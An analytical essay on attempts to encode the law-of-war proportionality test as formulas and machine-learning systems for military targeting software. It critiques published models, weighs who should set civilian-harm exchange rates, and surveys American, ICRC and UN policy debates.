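Lawyers and computer scientists in the Netherlands have tried to write the legal comparison itself as a calculation. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), by Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and van Engers, presents a weighting model that compares the incidental harm and the military advantage expected from an attack. The model is meant for decision-support systems, so a person would still decide. The four researchers also discuss whether such a model can explain its results and how it fits the standard of the reasonable commander. (Woodcock is among the lawyers who doubt that a calculation can replace the commander's qualitative judgment.)

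Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022), in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, go further and sketch a system that could take over all of a commander's targeting functions. They call it hypothetical and don't claim that anyone could build all its parts today. Neural networks could list the possible attacks, predict their results and score them. Explicit rules would then apply the legal tests. With M and H for advantage and harm, the three main tests are:

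| Legal duty | Formula |
|---|---|
| Choice between similar targets, Article 57(3) | if two targets have similar M, select the one with the lower H |
| Proportionality | an attack is legal if H/M ≤ p, and otherwise illegal |
| Minimizing harm | select the option with the lowest H/M |

The threshold p is the most harm that the system accepts per unit of advantage. At the command post, with p set to 2.25, the proportionality test gives these results:

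| Option | M | H | H/M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, large bomb | 10 | 20 | 2 | legal |
| B, small bomb | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | illegal |
| C, no attack | 0 | 0 | undefined | none |
| D, ground raid | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | legal |

The test permits the bomb that kills 20 people and forbids the one that kills 10, because p limits deaths per unit of advantage rather than total deaths. The system also needs a special rule for not attacking, since zero divided by zero is undefined. The test doesn't count the five soldiers who die in the raid.

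For any attack with a positive M, H/M ≤ p is the same condition as M − H/p ≥ 0. The proportionality test is therefore a weighted sum with c = 1/p and a cut-off at zero. Setting p to 2.25 sets c to about 0.44. Used this way, the sum determines whether an attack is permitted but doesn't by itself select the attack with the highest score.

The ratio test also requires something the weighted sum does not, a scale for M on which zero means no advantage and 10 means twice as much as 5. If officers rate advantage from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, every M rises by one. Differences between plans stay the same, so a weighted sum ranks them as before. But the small bomb's ratio falls from 10/4 to 10/5, or 2, and the bomb now counts as legal under the test.

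In this design, human annotators would look at possible results of attacks and score each one on every relevant value, such as military advantage or civilian lives. A machine-learning program would learn to predict these scores for new results, and the system would average the predictions, weighted by the probability of each result. Harm might therefore be a rating rather than a count of deaths, in which case p = 2.25 can't be interpreted without knowing the annotators' scale.

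Kwik and colleagues don't explain how to choose p. At the command post, both bombs are illegal if p is below 2, only the large one is legal between 2 and 2.5, and both are legal from 2.5 upward. All the difficulty of defining "excessive" now lies in choosing p and in the ratings it is applied to. Annotators may also disagree as widely as the lawyers and officers in the studies described earlier. A program trained on all their ratings could then learn an average that none of them accepts.

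### When the tests disagree

If 9 and 10 count as similar, the formula for similar targets selects the fuel depot (9 units, 4 deaths) over the bridge (10 units, 12 deaths), as Article 57(3) requires. The weighted sum got this case wrong. Kwik and colleagues don't define similarity. In a longer list, if 10 is similar to 9 and 9 is similar to 8, repeated comparisons could lead from a target worth 10 to one worth 8, even if those two aren't similar. As printed, the formula also selects whichever target comes second in a pair when the advantages aren't similar. A programmer would have to correct this, since Kwik and colleagues clearly intend the formula only as a filter for similar targets.

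The formula for minimizing harm is less faithful to the law. Kwik and colleagues use a ratio because commanders don't have to take a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. That reason is sensible, but the ratio can produce odd results. An attack that kills no civilians has a ratio of zero, so it ranks above every attack that might kill one, even if it achieves almost nothing. When both bombs and the raid are available, the formula selects the raid whether five soldiers would die or 500, unless the annotators have already counted soldiers' safety as part of M.

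The system also checks whether each attack meets the commander's goals. But it applies every test to the full list of options, then keeps only the attacks that passed them all and ranks those by military advantage. A nearly worthless attack that kills nobody could therefore be the only one to pass the harm test, and if it fails the goals test, the system has nothing to recommend. Even without such an attack, only one option can have the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, so there is never more than one attack left to rank.

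Two of the legal tests can also contradict each other. Take two targets with similar advantages:

| Target | M | H | H/M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Airfield | 18 | 19 | 1.06 |

The formula for similar targets selects the airfield because one fewer person would die, while the formula for minimizing harm selects the radar because its ratio is lower. Neither attack passes both tests, so the system recommends nothing, even though both are legal at p = 2.25.

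A designer could fix most of these faults, for example by comparing H directly between plans that achieve the same goal, but would still have to decide where own losses belong. Such faults are to be expected in a position paper that leaves the details for later. Because the tests are written down, a few lines of arithmetic were enough to find the faults.

### What agreement with expert labels proves

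Clara Maathuis, a computer scientist at the Open University of the Netherlands, has built several programs that assess proportionality by sorting attacks into categories rather than computing a ratio. In *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026), civilian injury, civilian death and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is either present or absent. Rules drawn from experts label each of the 54 possible combinations proportional or disproportional. For instance, an attack with low injury, medium death, damage to objects and low advantage is disproportional.

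A table like this can represent judgments that no fixed exchange rate fits, because each cell has its own label. But before using it to judge the large bomb, somebody has to decide whether 20 deaths is medium or high. The table then treats all death tolls within a category alike. Own losses aren't among the inputs.

*Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm to try to learn the 54 labels. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines the better ones, makes small random changes and repeats. Each candidate is a list of 54 verdicts and gets one point for every verdict that matches the experts' rules. After 120 rounds, the best candidate matched all 54. When Maathuis included psychological harm to civilians, the best candidate matched 52 after 250 rounds.

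The experts' labels were both the training signal and the test, so a perfect score shows only that the algorithm reproduced them. At best, it could produce the table that Maathuis already had. It could also have matched wrong labels, such as ones that called every massacre proportional, so the score doesn't show whether the experts were right.

The task was also very easy. Each case has its own entry in the list, so correcting one entry adds a point whatever the other entries are. A program could start with random verdicts, flip them one at a time and keep each flip that raised the score. It would match all 54 labels after trying 54 flips.

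For the same reason, the score of 52 isn't evidence that psychological harm makes proportionality harder to judge. The algorithm uses only the number of matches, never the meaning of a case, so on average any set of 54 labels should be equally hard to find. Maathuis attributes the slower progress and the two errors to more complex rules, but chance or the algorithm's settings are more likely explanations.

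In its present form, the method can't cope with incomplete knowledge of the rules, although Maathuis suggests that it could. The entries are independent, so if the experts had labeled only 50 cases, no candidate would gain or lose points for its verdicts on the other four, and the algorithm would fill them in more or less at random.

The system dynamics study has a similar limitation. Maathuis drew cases at random and found that 37.0 percent were disproportional when psychological harm was not counted and 44.4 percent when it was. These are the same proportions as in the table, where the experts' rules label 20 of the 54 cases disproportional without psychological harm and 24 with it. The simulation does show that these experts' rules become stricter when psychological harm counts, but the labels alone show that too, and real attacks aren't spread evenly over the 54 cases.

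An earlier program did much worse. *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Scharringa, 2025) combined a neural network with fuzzy logic, in which a toll can be partly medium and partly high. The program's four versions were right between 61 and 72 percent of the time. The most accurate version only had to choose between proportional and disproportional, without considering psychological harm. In the 2026 table, 34 of the 54 cases without psychological harm are proportional, so always answering "proportional" would be right 63 percent of the time. If the 2025 cases had a similar mix, the network had learned rather little.

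A network adjusts shared settings that affect many cases at once. This makes it harder to match every label but gives the network some chance of assessing a new case, which the genetic algorithm has no way to do. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the genetic algorithm models proportionality better than the network does.

Some better tests need no expert. If every other input stays the same, raising civilian deaths should never turn a disproportional attack into a proportional one, and raising military advantage should never do the opposite. All 54 cells are worth checking for such mistakes, because the system dynamics study at one point describes higher military advantage as pushing a case toward disproportional. That is probably a slip in the description, but if the labels contained the same error, a program that matched all of them would reproduce it.

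Researchers could also ask experts who hadn't written the rules to judge detailed accounts of new attacks, then compare how often the program agrees with the experts to how often they agree with each other. Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg (2020) took a step in this direction in *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting*, which presents a fuzzy-logic model for cyberattacks. Four military and technical experts discussed the model's results for two operations. The test was small, but the experts could at least object to a particular result. Even a large test would show only that a program judges attacks as those experts do.

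A program may also use inputs that have no place in the legal comparison. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates people and software assessing proportionality together. In its model, military advantage depends partly on how much authority the people delegate to the software. Delegating more authority can therefore change an attack's proportionality score even if the target and the civilians nearby stay the same. Comparing the scores with labels might not reveal this if authority and military advantage usually rose together in the test cases.

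### The case for explicit tests

Kwik and colleagues have a good argument for building such systems anyway. They want the legal tests to run as explicit steps that people can inspect, because commanders are expected by law to be able to account for an attack. An officer who asked why the program rejected the small bomb would see that the attack failed the proportionality test because 2.5 is more than 2.25, whereas the weighted sum would show only a lower score. Engineers could also test the predictions against data and, separately, ask lawyers to examine the rules. Maathuis makes a similar case for the genetic algorithm, whose finished list of verdicts anyone can read case by case.

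Explicit tests also give the same answer whenever the inputs are the same, which has some value when officers' judgments vary as much as the surveys suggest. It also means that a mistake in p or in one cell of the table would affect every attack to which it applies, while the mistakes of separate commanders might partly cancel out.

The argument is weakest where Kwik and colleagues separate the parts that must be transparent from those that needn't be. They would let neural networks score advantage and harm, because the law itself treats these as qualitative and subjective assessments. But most disputes about an attack concern those scores. The officer can see that 10/4 exceeds 2.25 but not why the small bomb's advantage is 4, when a score of 5 would make the attack legal. To explain that, the system would have to keep the annotators' ratings of similar results and their reasons for them.

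## Who would set the exchange rates

An army that wants a program to rank attacks by a single score can't wait for lawyers and philosophers to agree on c and s. Somebody has to choose the numbers, even if that only means accepting the defaults that came with the software. The table compares the candidates:

| Source of the rate | Authority | Relevant knowledge | Who could hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
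| Elected leaders | make law and policy for the armed forces | what voters value, but little about targets | voters and courts |
| Commanders | have the legal duty to judge each attack | what a target is worth | superiors, military and international courts |
| Legal advisers | advise but don't decide | the law, which contains no rate | superiors and professional bodies |
| Engineers and contractors | none beyond their contract | how the program reacts to a weight | the ministry that buys the software |
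| Annotators | none | depends on who gets the job | whoever hires them |
| The public, through surveys | none, since a survey isn't a vote | their own values | nobody |
| Past decisions | covered only those strikes | what commanders believed at the time | the original commanders, for their own strikes |

Elected leaders have the best claim to set s/c, the number of additional civilian deaths that offsets saving one soldier, because how much danger a country's soldiers should accept to protect foreign civilians is mostly a question of values. The ratio compares deaths with deaths, so setting it doesn't require a unit for military advantage. Leaders could start from Thomas Hurka's view that a nation must trade its soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives "at roughly one to one", quoted in Zając (2023), a paper on how autonomous weapons could respect proportionality.

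Zając tests this one-to-one rate on a real case. An American captain, under fire with two wounded soldiers, fired missiles at a building that the captain knew held a mother and her child. At that rate, the two civilian deaths are acceptable if the wounded soldiers would otherwise have died, but the captain would have had to hold fire if two mothers and four children had been inside. Hurka adds that killing 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers isn't necessarily wrong, because the comparison can't be that precise, whereas a program with the ratio set to exactly 1 would apply it that precisely.

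A legislature would find c much harder to set, because c means nothing without the scale for M. Suppose a parliament enacts c = 0.1 and officers rate the command post at 10. If the program has no better option, it then chooses the large bomb whenever it expects fewer than 100 civilian deaths. If the officers later switch to a scale that runs to 100 and rate the same post at 100, the limit rises to 1,000 deaths without any change to the law.

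Lawmakers could avoid this by setting limits for particular kinds of target. Zając proposes something similar for conventional wars of attrition, a "price tag" that gives each type of military hardware an acceptable amount of collateral damage. But Zając points out that a tank is worth more if it blocks the main road of a planned offensive. A single limit for all tanks would therefore either allow too much collateral damage in attacks on a tank parked in a depot or rule out some lawful attacks on the one blocking the road.

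Elected leaders also answer to voters, who include soldiers and their families but not the civilians near the target. These leaders would probably raise s/c as their side's losses mounted.

Commanders know more about targets, but what they know depends on their rank. Zając notes that a squad leader may attack a tank because it's about to fire, and seldom knows how destroying it will affect the campaign. Staff at headquarters know the plan but can't see conditions on the ground. Zając argues that commanders can sometimes judge military advantage and excessiveness hours or even days before a strike, and that such judgments are no less valid for being made early. That supports letting a commander set weights for one planned operation, but not for a whole war. Commanders would also disagree with each other, as the surveys of officers suggest, and many would favor the soldiers they know. Casualty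 cut-off values already delegate some authority to commanders, but they only determine who may approve a strike.

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. These lawyers could reject a rate that would permit plainly excessive attacks, but they can't derive the right rate from the law. Israeli military lawyers who tried to weigh lives against lives disagreed widely. Commanders could also mistake a rate approved by a lawyer for one set by law, and might stop asking whether a particular attack is excessive.

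If nobody else sets the weights, the engineers will. They understand best how each weight affects the plans, but they could change one in a routine update. Lowering the weight c from 0.1 to 0.08 raises the limit for the large bomb from 100 deaths to 125. Contractors may also hear more complaints from officers about targets the software held back than about deaths nobody counted. A ministry could require a named official to approve any change to the weights, as it would for a change to the rules of engagement.

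Kwik and colleagues sketched a system in which annotators would rate the results of attacks. Whoever chooses such annotators largely determines the exchange rate. If half of them would accept four civilian deaths to save a soldier and half would accept none, the average is two, and hiring more people from either group would change it. Surveys have the same problem, and the answers also change with the wording and with any advice people have just heard. A parliament could still use surveys to learn what voters think.

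Zając divides a proportionality judgment into estimating the harm, assessing the advantage and deciding whether the harm is excessive, and argues that different people can do each part. Analysts could estimate H, commanders rate M, and elected leaders set s/c, which seems a sensible way to use what each group knows. But with a formula, those who set c and those who rate M have to work together, or at least agree on a few reference targets, because either group can change the outcome without the other noticing.

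### Inferring the weights from past strikes

An army could avoid naming a rate by having a program work one out from its past decisions. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, because the program starts with behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. For strikes, a simple version would go like this:

1. Collect past decisions, each with the plans available, the estimates of M, H and L for each plan, and the plan the commander chose.
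2. Assume that commanders usually, but not always, preferred the plan with the higher score. A common formula makes the probability of choosing a plan proportional to e^R, where R is its score. At c = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the large bomb scores 8 and the raid 7.3, so a commander choosing between them would pick the bomb about two times in three.
3. Search for the c and s that make the recorded choices most probable.
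4. Use those weights to score new plans.

The records need to include attacks that commanders refused, and an army may never have written those down. An approved attack with no own losses suggests only that M was greater than c·H. Setting c to zero satisfies this for every attack with any military value. From a file of approved strikes alone, the program would therefore conclude that commanders gave civilian deaths no weight. (Unless the designer rules out negative weights, the formula in step 2 would push c below zero, as though commanders preferred plans that killed more people.)

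Even when the file is complete, undercounted deaths can lead the program to approve attacks that commanders would have refused. Suppose that commanders approved attacks on targets worth 10 units when the staff expected 20 civilian deaths, and refused them when the staff expected 25. The program infers that c, the weight they gave each civilian death, is between 0.4 and 0.5. Suppose also that these attacks killed about twice as many civilians as the staff expected, and nobody checked. Commanders who trusted the estimates would have refused a plan they expected to kill 40 people. A program that combines that weight with the same faulty estimates will keep approving attacks that kill about 40.

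Doubling all future estimates would fix this, but only if the commanders had believed the old ones. If they knew that about 40 people would die and approved the attacks anyway, their weight on a real death was between 0.2 and 0.25. Doubling the estimates while keeping the inferred weight would then make the program stricter than the commanders were. Many people would welcome that, but the program would no longer be following past decisions. The records don't show whether the commanders believed the estimates.

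Using official death counts from after the strikes instead of the estimates could be worse. A recorded toll of zero contains no information about c, because c times zero is zero whatever c is. In Somalia, where the official count is far below Airwars' estimate, many of the strikes that killed civilians would be useless for finding c. Recording civilians as fighters also distorts M. If a strike kills four fighters and six civilians but the record lists ten fighters, then at one unit per fighter it shows 10 units gained for no civilian deaths, when the true figures are 4 units for six deaths.

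The rules in force when commanders made their decisions also distort the weights. Under a rule of zero expected civilian deaths, a commander has to refuse a target worth 100 units if one civilian would probably die. If the program treats that refusal as a preference, it infers that c, the weight on one civilian death, is above 100. When a later or earlier rule allows 15 deaths in a strike on a junior fighter worth 1 unit, approving a strike expected to kill 15 civilians implies a c below 0.07. No single c fits both decisions, so the program returns a compromise that depends on how many strikes it has from each period. A designer can record which rule applied to each decision so that forced refusals don't count as evidence of what commanders preferred, but this leaves less data to learn from.

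Past commanders also never agreed to set a rate for future wars. Whoever chooses which years of records to include strongly influences the resulting rate, and that person may well be an engineer.

### Writing the weights down

However the army gets its weights, it can state them in a written order that people outside the engineering team can read, or leave them only in the code.

People can object to a written ratio before anybody has died. A legislator who sees that s/c is 5 can ask why a soldier counts for five civilians, which is hard to ask about a commander's instinct. With a fixed ratio, two villages in the same situation also get the same treatment. If investigators later decide that c was too low, they can rerun every past decision with a higher value and list the strikes for which the decision would have changed, which they couldn't do if the commander had never put the judgment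 into numbers.

A written rate also commits the state to a trade-off before it knows the facts of a case. At c = 0.1, the government has in effect approved 99 civilian deaths for this command post. Officers may come to treat that figure as an entitlement, and a minister who wanted to stop such an attack would have to explain why the government was ignoring its own rule. The order could reduce this problem by letting commanders refuse any attack that passes the formula but not approve any that fails it.

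A mistake in a written weight also affects every strike. If a clerk types 0.01 instead of 0.1 for the weight on civilian deaths, the limit on those deaths rises tenfold for every target until somebody notices.

Publishing the weights would help an enemy who is willing to use civilians as shields. Suppose half the people in the affected part of the building would die. An enemy who knows that c is 0.1 and guesses that the attacker rates the command post at 10 could work out that slightly more than 200 people in that part would make the large bomb score below zero.

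The ratio s/c might be even more useful to the enemy, because it determines whether the army prefers the bomb or the raid, regardless of how the officers rate the target. At a ratio of 5, the army switches to the raid once the bomb would kill more than 27 civilians. The enemy could put 55 people in the building and prepare an ambush. Article 51 of the Protocol forbids using civilians as shields, but it also keeps the attacker's duties toward them in force if the enemy does so, which means the attacker can't leave them out of H.

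Keeping the weights secret gives the army only limited protection, because an enemy can watch which targets it strikes and infer the weights much as the army's own program would. The enemy also has some evidence of strikes the army refused, since it knows which of its command posts were not bombed, though not whether the army had found them. The press has also reported casualty cut-off values from both American and Israeli sources.

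A reasonable middle course is to publish how the army sets the weights and who signs off on them, show the weights themselves to legislators and investigators with security clearances, and release them after the war. This keeps most of the benefit of inspection, but voters couldn't debate the weights while they were in use, and the civilians whose safety depended on them wouldn't know what they were.

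### Letting a commander choose

An army could also avoid fixing a rate by letting a commander choose from a table of plans, using knowledge that the program lacks. This fits the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to "machine processes".

One difficulty is time. Reuters reported in March 2026 (*Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, The Business Standard) that American forces had carried out thousands of targeted strikes against Iran in three weeks. Even 2,000 strikes would be about 95 a day, and one officer who spent ten minutes on each would work almost 16 hours a day. Ten officers on eight-hour shifts would have 50 minutes for each strike, so an army that wants careful choices can mostly get them by assigning more people. But the officers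 would then apply ten different exchange rates, and consistency was one of the main reasons for having a formula. Extra staff also don't help when a missile launcher will fire in two minutes.

Commanders may also just take whatever the software recommends. The cadets Tossell and colleagues tested deferred to human advisers about as much as to robots, but one program can give the same advice in every headquarters at once. If the program ranks plans by R, and commanders take the top one 95 percent of the time without much thought, whoever set c and s has made most of the decisions.

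An army could make deference less likely by listing the plans in random order without a total score, or by having commanders write down a choice before they see any recommendation. It could also measure deference in exercises by having staff put a clearly bad plan at the top of the list and count how many officers object. Without such a test, a rule that a person must make the final choice is weak evidence that the person is weighing the trade-offs.

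Deference also makes the records unreliable for inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the software starts with s/c at 5 and commanders nearly always accept its first plan. A program that later infers the ratio from their choices will find a value consistent with 5. The engineers may then conclude that experienced commanders have confirmed the original setting, when the program has only recovered the ratio the software started with.

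Another possibility is to show how each plan scores under several people's rates. Suppose the candidates for c run from 0.1 to 0.6, and s is 0.5:

| Plan | R at c = 0.1 | R at c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 8 | −2 |
| Small bomb | 3 | −2 |
| Ground raid | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The raid scores above zero at either rate, but whether the bombs do depends on whose rate is right. Zając quotes the legal scholar Adil Haque, who argues that soldiers should refrain from attacks that aren't clearly proportionate. An army that followed Haque could limit the commander to the raid or no attack. Planning could then continue while people disagree about c. But whoever proposes the highest c would have a veto, so the army would still have to decide whose rates to include.

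### American policy and Maven

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (2023), on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no exchange rate between civilian deaths, own losses and military advantage. It also applies to weapons, so it contains no rule for how planning software should score a plan.

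Maven is the most important software in American targeting, and it now does much more than find vehicles in drone footage. Reuters describes it as a command-and-control platform that analyzes battlefield data and identifies targets, and as the military's primary AI operating system. In a memo dated March 9, 2026, which DefenseScoop (2026) also obtained, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, an official program with stable long-term funding. Reuters expected this to take effect by the end of September. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's chief AI office and made the Army responsible for future contracts with Palantir.

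Maven has spread quickly. Every regional command was already using it in March (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). By September it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

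None of this shows that Maven contains an exchange rate. A system can identify targets without one, but ranking them does require one in a sense, because a list sorted only by military value gives civilian harm a weight of zero, even if the staff assess that harm later.

Senators were working on restrictions by July 2026. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) describe steps to regulate how the Defense Department develops and uses AI, and see important gaps in the protection of civilians. Their description is too general to show whether any bill covers numerical trade-offs. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) discussed in *Questions for Congress* what legislators should ask defense officials about AI targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm. Legislators interested in exchange rates could ask whether any targeting software ranks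 plans or targets by a score, what that score leaves out, and who approved its weights.

### The Red Cross and the United Nations

The ICRC wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Its position paper requires commanders who use one to assess in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, wherever and whenever the weapon is active. The paper explicitly excludes decision-support systems, so it doesn't directly cover a program that only recommends plans.

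The ICRC proposes no exchange rate. It would mostly avoid the need for one by confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians, where H is zero for every plan and c has no effect. Zając, who is much more favorable to these weapons, suggests the same restriction as one of three ways to make them comply with proportionality. In its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

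The group it was addressing meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member countries. The group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with a person assessing the legal obligations. States would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can carry out by itself. They would also take measures against automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The draft has no formula for weighing civilian deaths against advantage, but it does bear on who may change a weight. States would review any modification that significantly affects a weapon's expected effects, and would prevent a system from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention. Like the ICRC's paper, the draft covers systems that attack without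 human intervention and not software that advises a commander.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The group's chair said the report still requires control and human judgment, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. Turkey said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the references to human judgment create no new legal standards. If Turkey is right, a state could satisfy the text with almost any arrangement that already complies with the law of war, including one in which a commander sets the weights in advance.

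States then met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) describes the final night of the meeting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The United States had asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Experts will now report back in 2028, and the decision leaves open whether the result will be binding.

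A stronger outcome would probably not have set an exchange rate either, because the dispute was over whether to restrict the weapons and how binding the rules should be. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds said that having an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions crosses a moral red line, a problem better technology can't fix. A government that accepted this could still let software recommend attacks to its commanders, and would then have to decide who sets the weights.
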